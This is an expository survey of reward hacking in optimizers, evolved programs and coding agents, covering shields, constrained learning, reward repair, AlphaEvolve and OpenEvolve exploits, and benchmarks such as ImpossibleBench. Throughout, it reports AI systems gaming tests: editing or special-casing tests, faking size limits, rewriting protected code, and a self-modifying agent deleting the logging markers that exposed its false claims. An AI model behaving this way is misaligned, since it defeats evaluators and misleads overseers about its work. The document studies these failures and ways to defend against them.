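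Suppose a water tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow. Once opened, its valve must stay open for three seconds and adds up to 2 litres per second. Opening it at 95 litres could add 6 litres and make the tank overflow, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 94 litres. This calculation uses the worst case, so its model of the tank need not be exact. But the guarantee fails if the valve can add 3 litres per second. Similarly, a shield for hide-and-seek that assumed solid walls would not have accounted for the ramps.

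Constrained reinforcement learning limits how often something may happen on average. The agent maximizes its expected reward subject to the condition

J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_C(π) is the fraction of time that policy π spends doing something unwanted and d is the highest fraction the designer accepts. A common method subtracts a penalty with coefficient λ and adjusts λ during training:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (J_C(π) − d))

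where η sets the speed of adjustment. If the designer accepts 1 percent of the time in lava and the agent spends 5 percent there, λ rises. Once the agent is below 1 percent, λ falls again. The designer chooses the 1 percent, and training finds the penalty that achieves it.

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) argue in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that constraints make it easier for designers, including video game designers, to specify the behavior they want. A limit such as "in lava at most 1 percent of the time" has a readable meaning, like a limit in centimetres, that a penalty coefficient lacks. Penalties also get harder to set as requirements are added, because the weights affect one another. With four requirements and five possible weights for each, a designer would have 625 combinations to try.

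This argument is convincing for behaviour that the designer can name and measure beforehand. It helps much less with an exploit like the recharging shields. Nobody would have thought of limiting how much enemies recover, and even after the exploit was found, the right limit would be hard to choose, because shields also recharge in normal play when a unit retreats. Subtracting the recovered points is simpler. Constrained learning also allows violations during training and controls only the average, so an agent could meet a 1 percent limit on time in lava by avoiding it in 99 games and spending the whole of the hundredth in it. A safety shield is more suitable for a tank that must never overflow.

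### Experts who overfit their rewards

Designers usually correct a reward by trial and error, training an agent, watching what it does and editing the reward. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this process in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, using computational experiments and observing experts at work. They found that designers can overfit a reward to the learning algorithm and settings used to test it, so that it works less well with others. The experts' rewards showed signs of this problem. The swarm researchers who tuned programs until they worked in a simulator may have made a similar mistake.

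In the test problem, an agent on a small grid has to eat as often as possible but can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and food and water are in different places. Experts tended to reward each situation according to how good it was on its own, which can fail because the agent maximizes the total reward. For example, an expert might give 1 point per step when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 when it is only hungry, and 0 when it is thirsty. This ranking is sensible, but an agent that stays beside the water earns 0.5 points every step and never eats. If an agent that travels between food and water spends 40 percent of its time satisfied and 60 percent thirsty, it averages only 0.4.

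Booth and colleagues did not compare these experts with others who wrote limits, so the study does not show that limits would have been less prone to error. A designer can also overfit a limit by tightening it until one algorithm behaves well. The results do show that a good outcome in the designer's own test is poor evidence that the reward is right, and retesting with another algorithm would be an easy way to check it.

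### Repairing a reward from comparisons

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a way to automate the editing of a reward function. The method keeps the designer's reward and adds a correction, which a neural network calculates for each step. It needs a reference policy, such as a simple rule of thumb or an older controller, but this policy does not have to be very good.

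The method trains an agent on the current reward and pairs its runs with runs of the reference policy. A judge says which run in each pair is better, and the method adjusts g until the total rewards agree with these judgments as far as possible. It then trains the agent again. The calculation assumes that the judge prefers run A to run B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

where R_A and R_B are the runs' total rewards. A lead of two points thus corresponds to an 88 percent chance of being preferred.

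A wrong ranking can be corrected by raising the preferred run's score or lowering the rejected run's. In one test, an agent has to water tomatoes in a small grid, but they all look watered when it stands at a sprinkler. Suppose the faulty reward gives 100 points for standing there and 40 to a reference policy that really waters some of the tomatoes. The judge prefers the reference run, so the method could add more than 60 points to that run or take more than 60 from the other. Raising the reference run's score might teach the agent to copy the reference policy and water only some of the tomatoes. The method therefore favours lowering the rejected run's score, and it avoids changing rewards where the original ranking was right. It relaxes both preferences over time in case they don't suit the task.

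Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. The first three are based on the environments that Pan and colleagues used:

| Task | Flaw in the original reward | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules | Left out the political cost of lockdowns | Strict rules even when infections were low |
| Insulin treatment | Put the cost of treatment first | Saved money at the expense of the patient's health |
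| Highway traffic | Used average speed | Blocked the on-ramp |
| Watering tomatoes | Counted tomatoes that only looked watered | Never watered all of them |

After two corrections, the repaired rewards produced much better policies than every alternative in three of the tasks. In traffic, the method did about as well as learning a reward entirely from comparisons. By the end, the method matched or beat all the alternatives, and its policies outperformed the reference policy in every task. It still did at least as well as the alternatives when the reference policy was random.

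One alternative kept the faulty reward and penalized the agent for visiting different situations from the reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that their repairs to the reward worked better. This is one of the few direct comparisons between correcting an objective and restricting an agent's behaviour, but it was a hard test for restriction. The reference policies were mediocre, so staying close to them ruled out good behaviour as well as exploits. The penalty was also general, rather than a rule aimed at a known fault, such as a ban on stopping on the on-ramp.

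The judge was a program that used the true reward, with some random errors, because collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much. Real people might miss the harm in a long run of insulin doses or traffic data, as the people judging the simulated hand missed that it only appeared to grasp an object. The main results average only three training runs per method. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that the repaired policy will eventually do at least as well as the reference policy, under strong assumptions that include error-free judgments. In practice, the repaired rewards for traffic and the pandemic still worked under longer training, but in the insulin task performance eventually got worse as the agent continued to optimize the repaired reward.

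## Evolved programs that satisfied their tests

A programmer can check a program by running it on inputs with known answers, so an optimizer can evolve programs and score each one by the tests it passes. But tests cover only some of the inputs a program will receive. When run, a candidate program can also delete files, stall, or change code that the evaluator relies on.

### GenProg and its tests

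GenProg (2009) evolves patches for faulty C programs. The user supplies the program, some tests that it passes and at least one that it fails. GenProg deletes, copies and reorders the program's existing code, and stops when a variant passes every test. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) explains that this approach assumes the ingredients of a repair are already in the program. The design space is therefore narrow, but it includes deletion, and removing a feature is often the easiest way to stop it from failing.

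One of GenProg's first subjects was a small web server that attackers could take over through POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a site. The server had five tests of ordinary functions, such as fetching a page. GenProg removed the POST function. Weimer (2013), one of GenProg's developers, recalls in the talk *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* that adding a sixth test produced a high-quality repair.

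MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. The repaired program always returned an empty list, which passed because it contains nothing out of order. Adding more tests led to a better repair. A test could also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

Both repairs changed the objective. Forbidding GenProg to delete code would have blocked both exploits, but also some acceptable patches. For instance, GenProg stopped an attack on the directory server OpenLDAP by deleting a faulty loop. The deletion limited the server to 127 kinds of request tag, which made no practical difference because OpenLDAP defines only 30.

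In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. Lehman and colleagues report that perfect scores suddenly appeared among programs that were clearly broken. One program had deleted the files, and the test gave a perfect score when they were missing. Every other program in the population then got a perfect score too, so the scores no longer distinguished good programs from bad.

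Counting a missing answer file as a failure would have removed the reward for deleting it, but once a program had deleted the file, every program tested afterwards would have failed, including good ones. The researchers would also have needed to restore the files before each test or make them read-only. Making them read-only restricts the design space, but it excludes no genuine repairs because none needs to change the correct answers.

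A third project limited the processor time a program could use, to stop programs that ran forever. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used almost no processor time because a sleeping program performs no calculations. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped both sleeping and endless calculation, as long as programs that ran out of time also failed the test. But elapsed time is a less steady measure, because a busy computer can make a good program miss its deadline.

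Lehman and colleagues say that changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviours eventually solved all these problems, but they don't say which of the two solved the deleted files or the sleeping programs. Only a limit on what programs could do would have prevented some other behaviours, because a low score stops a program from reproducing only after it has run. Weimer describes variants that used up memory until the operating system shut down GenProg itself, and others that emailed the developers so often that Amazon's cloud service suspected spam.

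Weimer suggests asking whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass each test. A crash had counted as a pass with the programming language PHP, because its test software and GenProg's interpreted an error code differently.

### Wider searches that found fewer correct patches

Passing the tests was weak evidence that a repair was correct. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined the patches reported for GenProg and two similar systems. The overwhelming majority were incorrect. Most did not produce the right outputs for the test inputs, and had been accepted because of errors in the evaluation software.

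Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, then studied how the size of the design space affects the result. They used 69 real defects in eight large open-source programs, for which GenProg had produced only one correct patch. Their systems, SPR and Prophet, could produce a correct patch for 19 of the defects. The first patch to pass all the tests was correct for 11 defects with SPR and 15 with Prophet.

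They widened the design space by letting the systems edit more places in each program and make more kinds of edit. They compared 16 versions of the space, with a limit of 12 hours per search. Together, these versions contained correct patches for 24 defects. But in the wider versions, the systems often found correct patches for fewer defects than before.

One reason was that testing the extra candidates took time. The other was that many more wrong patches passed the tests, so the search could stop at one before reaching a correct patch. Suppose the search tries patches in random order, and the space contains c correct patches and w wrong ones that pass. The first patch to pass is correct with probability c / (c + w). With one correct patch and 500 wrong ones, that is about 0.2 percent. If a wider space adds 500 more wrong patches that pass but no correct ones, the probability roughly halves.

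In most of the programs, wrong patches that passed the tests were hundreds to a thousand times as common as correct ones. In PHP they were typically only tens of times as common, a difference Long and Rinard attribute to PHP's test suite, which was at least ten times as large as any of the others. With one correct patch and 20 wrong ones, the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch is correct rises to almost 5 percent. Better tests therefore make a wide design space more useful, because they remove wrong patches without removing correct ones.

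Prophet learned from patches written by people and tried similar ones first. This made a correct patch more likely to come up early without removing any patches from the design space. A language model that proposes edits may have a similar advantage over GenProg's random changes, since it has also learned from code written by people.

### One function or a whole file

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind used on the cap set problem, lets a language model rewrite a single function inside a fixed program called a skeleton. For cap sets, this function assigns each point of the grid a priority, and the skeleton adds points in order of priority, skipping any that would form a line with two already chosen. Even a nonsensical function produces a valid cap set, so a high score means the search has found a large one.

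This skeleton can build any of the largest cap sets. If a function gives the highest priorities to the points of such a set, the skeleton accepts all of them and then rejects every other point. But it does rule out other ways of building the set, such as adding points and later removing some. The function also needs to be fairly short, because FunSearch typically evolves no more than 10 to 20 lines of code.

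AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, can evolve a file of several hundred lines in any programming language. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 problems. It matched the best known solutions to most of them and improved on several. The researchers usually had it evolve a program that searches for a solution within a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and scored the best solution the program found.

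The user marks the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change. Everything outside these blocks stays fixed, including the code that calculates the score (Bérczi, *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, 2026). Within a block, the language model can replace the whole method, which FunSearch's skeleton would not allow. But without a skeleton to guarantee a valid result, the evaluator has to check each result. In a geometric example from Bérczi's *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), the evolved code proposes only the centres of some circles, and the fixed code rejects badly formed answers and works out the radius.

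With a checker like this, it doesn't matter how the program found its answer. If the circles fit, the solution is valid even if the program guessed it. GenProg's patches had no such check, because nobody could test a repaired web server on every possible request.

Restricting what a program sees can also help it generalize. When Georgiev and colleagues wanted a method that worked for problems of any size, they showed AlphaEvolve its earlier best solutions only for small sizes. The resulting programs generalized better than those with access to more data, probably because they had to rely on simpler patterns.

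### Exploits of numerical checks

Some mathematical conditions are harder to check than whether circles overlap. Georgiev and colleagues observed AlphaEvolve exploiting faults in the setup instead of solving the problem, which they call a "cheating phenomenon". One such fault was checking a condition only at separate points when it should hold everywhere.

Suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator checks it at points 0.001 apart. The function could be zero at every checked point and negative between them. But if its slope is never steeper than 10, it can fall at most 10 × 0.0005 = 0.005 below its value at the nearest checked point, which is never more than 0.0005 away. Requiring a value of at least 0.005 at every checked point therefore guarantees that the function is never negative. This check also rejects some valid functions, but it can reject fewer with a finer grid.

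Restricting the design space can make the same check exact. If the function must be straight between neighboring checked points and is nonnegative at those points, it is also nonnegative between them. The designer gives up curved functions, but straight segments can approximate most curves closely. In many problems about functions, Georgiev and colleagues restricted the search to functions described by a finite set of numbers anyway, since a computer cannot search all possible functions.

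Terence Tao, who worked on the study, has described a conservative score for the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest flat shape that can turn a corner in a corridor. The score counted only the parts of the shape that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the move. Otherwise, a shape could have cut through the corner between two moments the evaluator checked.

However, a strict check can leave the search without guidance. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues used a continuous score based on the distances between the cylinders, rather than the more obvious count of how many touch. This score rewarded near misses and made the search faster and more successful. A near miss is not a solution, so a designer who uses such a score still needs an exact check at the end.

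### Eleven mathematicians using AlphaEvolve

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 11 outside mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months. The participants set up more than 2,300 experiments and published several papers on the results. The researchers interviewed them and analysed their messages and experiment records. The paper calls reward hacking "a frequent failure pattern" but does not report what percentage of the experiments it affected.

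One participant reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and redefined its length. In Python, a program can choose what number the standard length function returns for such a list. If an evaluator uses that function to count the spheres in an arrangement, it could count ten spheres as a thousand.

AlphaEvolve could not edit the evaluation function in these experiments, but this exploit worked without editing it because the evaluator used a number supplied by the candidate's own object without checking it. A designer could prevent this by accepting only ordinary lists of numbers, which is a design limit, or by having the evaluator count the spheres one at a time. The first rule is simpler and also blocks other disguised objects. Bäuerle and colleagues do not say which fix the participant chose.

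A critique agent, a language model with a list of known exploits, checked each setup before the experiment began. Participants found it helpful, and catching a flaw early could save days of computing. But exploits still appeared often during the experiments. One participant said that, often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Bäuerle and colleagues do not list the exploits the agent missed. New exploits were probably the hardest for it to catch, because it worked from patterns seen in earlier experiments. The researchers acknowledge they have limited evidence of how well such tools work.

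Participants therefore corrected their objectives repeatedly. They ran a short experiment, looked at pictures of the results, closed any loophole and started again. One participant wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few flat cuts as possible. Because the score was a whole number, it rarely changed and didn't show whether the search was getting closer. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested accepting incomplete solutions with a high penalty for each missed edge. The participant worried that a solution covering 99 percent of the edges might look nothing like a complete one, so partial credit would lead the search in the wrong direction.

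The study comes mostly from AlphaEvolve's developers, and the participants had no strict limit on computing power. Researchers who pay for each experiment could afford fewer corrections, so a restriction that prevents a whole class of exploits might be worth more to them.

### Edits outside the marked block

Marking a block protects the rest of the program only if the software enforces the marks. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, to evolve programs that choose which data a language model keeps when it processes a long prompt. The model would otherwise store data about every piece of text, which takes up a lot of memory. The researchers scored each program by how well the model then answered questions.

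Two evolved programs were supposed to sort pieces of text by importance and return only the top ones, discarding 88 percent of the data. Both scored 95.6, close to the 95.7 the model scored with all its data, and the researchers found that both were keeping everything. A small edit had removed the step that cut the list short, and the evaluator never checked the list's length. With that step restored, the programs scored 68.2 and 27.0.

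Poudel and colleagues changed the evaluator to reject any program that kept the wrong amount of data, rather than give it a low score. A small penalty might not have worked, because keeping all the data raised one program's score by 27 points and the other's by almost 69.

In a later run, the code that cut the list was outside the block marked for editing. The best program after 1,073 rounds scored about 90.7 and worked as intended. By round 1,264, a program that kept everything and scored about 96 had replaced it. The language model had rewritten the protected code. OpenEvolve's standard prompt did not mention the markers, and the software that applied the edits did not reject changes outside the block. The search did not keep the earlier, working program after the exploit replaced it.

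The researchers propose telling the language model about the marks, rejecting edits outside them and checking the output. Rejecting those edits would take about ten lines of code. The output check is still necessary because the first two programs contained the same mistake in code that the model was allowed to edit.

Marks can also record what a language model did without limiting what it may do. DeepEvolve, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) present in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research*, tells the model to put marks around any new code it changes.

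The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent from 2025 that rewrites its own code, sometimes claimed to have run tests when it had not. Its developers tried to reduce this with a score that used markers in the agent's logs to detect false claims. One version got a perfect score by removing the code that logged the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. The developers discovered this by tracing the agent's history of changes. The instruction would have been unnecessary if the agent had been unable to edit the logging code.

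In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolved faster programs for Nvidia's graphics chips. Outside users soon found that some of the reported speed gains were false. Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited how the evaluation code handled memory, which let some programs avoid the check for correct answers. The company then made the evaluation more robust and said it would revise its paper.

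### Comparing narrow and wide editable regions

Poudel and colleagues also tried letting the language model edit less of the program. In one 500-round run, the model could change both how the program scored the text and how it selected what to keep, and the best program scored 73.4. In another 500-round run, the model could change only the scoring formula, and the best program scored 90.1.

The narrower version also made the measurements that proved most useful more prominent in the code. The language model had not used them in the first run, although the documentation listed them, and it did not use them in four more runs of the wider version with other search settings. The better result may therefore have come from showing the model what was available rather than from restricting it. The researchers also ran the narrower version only once at this length, so its high score could partly be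 luck.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) reports an advantage from giving the agent much more freedom. Its system, Vesper, gives a coding agent a folder of files, including the evaluation code. The agent can read and edit the files, run tests and fix its mistakes before it submits a program. The paper compares Vesper with OpenEvolve, which prompts a language model for one edit at a time, on the task of fitting 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

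With the same language model and the same budget of 40 million tokens, Vesper scored 2.636 and OpenEvolve scored 2.541. AlphaEvolve had scored about the same as Vesper. Vesper tested only about 450 programs to OpenEvolve's 1,500, but spent more effort on each.

Vesper's agents also produced many exploits. Without a check for them, the highest recorded score was more than ten billion. This is impossible because the circles cannot cover more than the square's area of 1, so the sum of their squared radii is at most 1/π. The sum of 26 radii is therefore at most √(26/π), or about 2.88. Ishibashi and colleagues discarded all scores above 3 in the runs without a check, but this would not catch an exploit that scored 2.7.

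In other runs, a second agent inspected each program for exploits. It flagged 7.8 percent of the stronger model's programs in one setup and 16.6 percent in another, but none of the weaker model's. The weaker model produced about 375 programs in these runs, so a rate of 7.8 percent would have meant about 29 exploits. The difference is unlikely to be chance, and it fits the earlier finding that more capable agents can do more damage under a flawed reward. However, the inspector used the weaker model, which may have missed some of the stronger model's subtler exploits.

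The stronger model's best score was 2.63599 with or without inspection in one setup and slightly lower with inspection in the other, so the best scores do not support Ishibashi and colleagues' claim that inspection improved its results. Removing exploits was still necessary to know which scores were real.

This comparison does not show whether a wider editable region causes more exploits, because the researchers did not measure OpenEvolve's rate. Vesper's agents could also test and correct their own work, which may explain the better scores. *CVEvolve* (2026) describes a similar advantage in processing scientific data, where an agent that could plan its own work produced a program with an error of 0.12 on new data, compared with 0.23 for OpenEvolve. That comparison also changed both how the system worked and which code it could edit.

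Long and Rinard's older experiment is still the clearest test of the effect of design-space width, because the same two systems searched every version of the space using the same tests. A similar experiment on language-model systems would keep the model, budget and evaluator fixed, vary only the editable block, and count both valid improvements and exploits.

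## Coding agents with locked tests or corrected rewards

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files, run commands and try again when a test fails. Like GenProg's evolved patches, the code it writes can pass the tests without doing what the programmer wanted. Anyone who uses a finished agent can lock or hide the test files, or give the agent stricter instructions, but only the people who train the model can correct its reward.

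### Tests that contradict the task

A passed test doesn't normally show whether an agent solved the problem honestly. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed this doubt in *ImpossibleBench* by writing tests that no honest solution could pass. They altered 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, and 103 short but difficult problems from LiveCodeBench. In the "one-off" version of each task, one test expects a wrong answer, such as 5 from a function that should double 2. In the "conflicting" version, an extra test contradicts a correct one. They instructed agents to follow the written description, leave the tests alone and stop if the tests were wrong.

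The agents could read and edit the tests. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48%, and o3 39%. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems.

For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any altered test that the original, correct fix still passed, so a solution that passed the remaining tests almost certainly violated the task description. These violations may not always have been deliberate. In one case, Opus 4.1 explained its change as a way to stay compatible with older software, and it is unclear whether the model had misunderstood the task.

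### Read-only and hidden tests

Zhong and colleagues then restricted access to the SWE-bench tests in two ways. In the read-only setting, they restored the original tests before scoring, so an agent gained nothing by editing them. In the hidden setting, agents could not see the tests.

Hiding the tests brought exploits close to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of this loss, but stopped only the exploits that depended on editing a test. This worked especially well with Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing tests.

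By a rough calculation, read-only tests could reduce exploits much more for some models than for others. On the conflicting tasks, Opus 4.1 had an exploit rate of 50 percent, and the Claude models edited tests in more than 79 percent of their exploits. If Opus 4.1 did not switch to another method, read-only tests would cut its rate to about 10 percent. GPT-5 had a rate of 54 percent and used each of four methods in more than 14 percent of its exploits. The three methods other than editing tests made up at least 42 percent of its exploits, so with read-only tests it would still exploit about 23 percent of the tasks or more.

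Hiding tests lowers agents' scores because the tests often contain details that the written description leaves out. Some of the drop may also come from faults in SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that some of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions. When such a test is hidden, an agent with a correct solution can fail because it can't see how to adapt the solution to the test. Hiding tests would probably lower scores less if the tests were better.

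### Exploits that no permission forbids

File permissions can stop an agent from changing a test or reading an answer key, but not from special-casing, which means writing a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers. If the visible tests call a function with ten inputs, a program that stores those ten answers passes every test and may fail on everything else. The agent can write this program just by reading the tests and editing the file it is supposed to edit, which an honest solution also requires.

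A designer can let agents see some tests and keep others for the final score. The visible tests still guide the agents, but a program that has memorized them fails the hidden ones. This changes the evaluator rather than the design space. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) used hidden tests to detect exploits in short programming problems, but found that the tests added very little to a language model judge. Hidden tests could be more useful on larger projects, where judges may be less reliable. In the *ImpossibleBench* experiments, judges caught 86 to 89 percent of exploits on the LiveCodeBench problems but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench.

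Tasks outside programming may have no file to lock. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave agents eight kinds of task, five of which involved no coding. In one of these five, a customer service agent has to end each conversation with a link for the customer to rate it. The agent can raise its average rating by leaving out the link when the customer is angry. Restricting the agent's permissions can't stop it from leaving out the link, but the company could remove that choice by having its software send the link automatically.

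In another task, an agent has to complete several assignments, but the file describing one of them is empty. The scoring program checks only that every answer has the right format, so an invented answer passes. Locking the scoring program wouldn't prevent this, because the agent doesn't need to alter it. The designer would have to score a report that the file is empty at least as highly as an invented answer.

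### A hardened environment for longer jobs

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested restrictions on agents doing longer jobs, such as cleaning a data set, training a statistical model on it and reporting the model's accuracy. There were four kinds of job, each with six steps. Agents worked in a sandbox, a computer environment without internet access. They could do every step honestly or take shortcuts, such as using leftover grading data or making up the results of an earlier step.

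The grader recalculated the answers outside the sandbox, and a separate program searched the agent's logs for exploits. A run could therefore count as both correct and exploitative. Thaman checked 50 runs that the program had flagged and 50 that it had not, and found three wrongly flagged runs and no missed exploits.

| Model | Task success (%) | Exploit rate, standard version (%) | Exploit rate, hard version (%) |
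|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.0 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3-mini | 82.6 | 7.1 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 84.8 | 8.4 | 15.2 |
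| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |

The hard version offered the same shortcuts but had more data and tighter limits on time and memory. A successful run without shortcuts typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, although the small increases for the two Claude 4.5 models could each be due to chance. A low exploit rate on easy jobs is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low on hard ones.

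Thaman then hardened the environment by removing files that the job didn't need, varying names or codes between runs, protecting the grader and its files, and checking the intermediate steps. Together these changes cut the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent. Task success went from 83.2 to 82.8 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Success could have fallen by as much as 5.7 percentage points if every agent that lost its shortcut had then failed, so most of these agents apparently completed the task without an exploit.

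The hardening combined both kinds of response. Removing files restricts what an agent can do, checking intermediate steps improves the evaluator, and protecting the grader does some of each. Applied alone, protecting the grader cut the exploit rate from 6.5 percent to 3.8 percent, removing files cut it to 4.1 percent, checking intermediate steps to 4.4 percent, and varying names to 5.2 percent. These reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, more than the original rate, so some of the changes must have blocked the same exploits.

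The reduction might be smaller elsewhere. Thaman writes that the original environment had no deliberately added weaknesses and resembled common practice, but it did include decoy files that the hardened version left out. The 6.5 percent rate is also higher than the 4.6 percent average of the standard rates in the table. It may include the "chained" jobs, in which agents completed several steps in a row. Exploits became much more common once a chain reached its fifth step, the first with a result that the agent could not check.

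### Why exploit rates vary so much

Claude Sonnet 3.7 exploited 70 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 3.9 percent of Thaman's standard tasks, partly because Thaman's tasks had honest solutions. This may also explain why difficulty had opposite effects in the two studies. Zhong and colleagues found more exploits on tasks that had been easier in the original benchmark, while Thaman found more on harder versions. Zhong and colleagues' altered tasks had no honest solutions, so difficulty mainly made exploits harder to find, whereas Thaman's hard versions made only the honest work longer.

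Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested frontier models in eight settings, and every model exploited the task at least sometimes in most of them. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. The researchers also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The exploit rate rose in every pair, by between 32 and 170 percent of its earlier value. On average, it rose 43 percent in the non-coding tasks and 301 percent in the coding tasks.

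Thaman found a similar difference between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from the same base model. Developers trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate reinforcement learning as the cause. But it fits the idea that models learn to look for shortcuts when training rewards them for passing imperfect tests.

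Instructions can change these rates even when permissions stay the same. Stricter wording cut GPT-5's exploit rate from 92 to 1 percent on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, but only from 66 to 54 percent on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. Letting agents stop and ask for a person reduced the SWE-bench rate further, to 9 percent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 percent for o3, but made much less difference to Opus 4.1. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that a similar option helped with OpenAI's and xAI's models but not with the others.

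More recent agents have the same weakness. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested seven frontier agents on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, and judges classified 57.1 percent of runs as exploits. Instructions that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

### Penalties for a known loophole

Developers can try to train the behaviour away. *Steering RL Training* (2025) describes experiments with Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems of medium and high difficulty. The model earned a reward when its program passed the tests, but a loophole in the environment let the program replace the function that ran them. Unlike *ImpossibleBench*, the experiments did not use wrong tests, because a model might treat a wrong test as an instruction.

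Before training, the model used or tried to use the loophole in 0.09 percent of its answers. In every run with the loophole open, it learned the exploit within about 100 training steps, and afterwards it used it on 79 percent of the test problems. In another 14 percent, it solved the problem but also replaced the test function. When the researchers closed the loophole before training, the exploit rate stayed at about zero.

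They then left the loophole open and used a monitor to identify exploits. Under a penalty, the model lost as many points for a flagged answer as it would have gained for a correct one. Under screening, flagged answers had no influence on training. The researchers ran each version three times:

| Change to training | Exploits after training | Coding performance |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, perfect monitor | About 0% | Better than with the loophole closed |
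| Screening, perfect monitor | 0.9% | Better than with the loophole closed |
| Penalty, monitor 90% accurate | 15% on average, mostly from one run | Worse than with a perfect monitor |
| Penalty, probe | 0% | Better than with a judge |
| Screening, probe | One run of three learned the exploit | Better than with a judge |
| Penalty, language-model judge | Largely prevented | Clearly reduced |
| Screening, language-model judge | Two runs of three learned the exploit | Clearly reduced |
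| Prompt asking for exploits during training | Varied widely between runs | Lowest with the prompt that prevented the most exploits |

The probe was a small classifier that read the model's internal activity, and the judge was another language model that read its answers. Screening was less effective than a penalty because it only ignored exploits, so the model could keep the related habit of replacing the test function in correct answers. With a penalty, a flagged exploit scored no higher than an ordinary wrong answer, so training discouraged it whenever the model's other answers scored higher.

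Closing the loophole restricts the design space, so these experiments directly compare that approach with penalizing the exploit. The best penalties prevented the exploit just as well and led to slightly better programs. This advantage surprised the researchers, who could not fully explain it. They suggest that replacing the test function may be correlated with poor reasoning, which the penalty would also discourage.

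But a perfect monitor is not a realistic alternative to closing the loophole. It flagged programs that passed their own tests but failed the real ones, so it needed the real test results. A developer who had those results could use them as the reward instead. The automatic reward repairs for traffic and insulin treatment had a similar limitation, because their judge used the true reward.

The ICLR 2026 version of *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* adds a task in which the model answers patients' medical questions. Its best interventions performed about as well as training without the loophole and did not significantly increase exploits. The medical reward gives one point for agreeing with a doctor's answer and half a point for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient. The loophole is part of the reward, so the simplest repair is to remove the half point, which corrects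 the objective. A rule against agreeing with patients would also exclude correct answers, because half of the patients suggest the right diagnosis.

### Monitors that don't know the exploit

The researchers in the first study gave the probe and the judge an important advantage by training the probe on examples of this particular exploit and describing the exploit in the judge's instructions. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, made the test more realistic by training the main probe on other kinds of data and giving the judge only a general description of exploits. They ran each version ten times. With simple penalties, the model still learned the exploit in most runs, and coding performance ended well below that of the model trained without the loophole.

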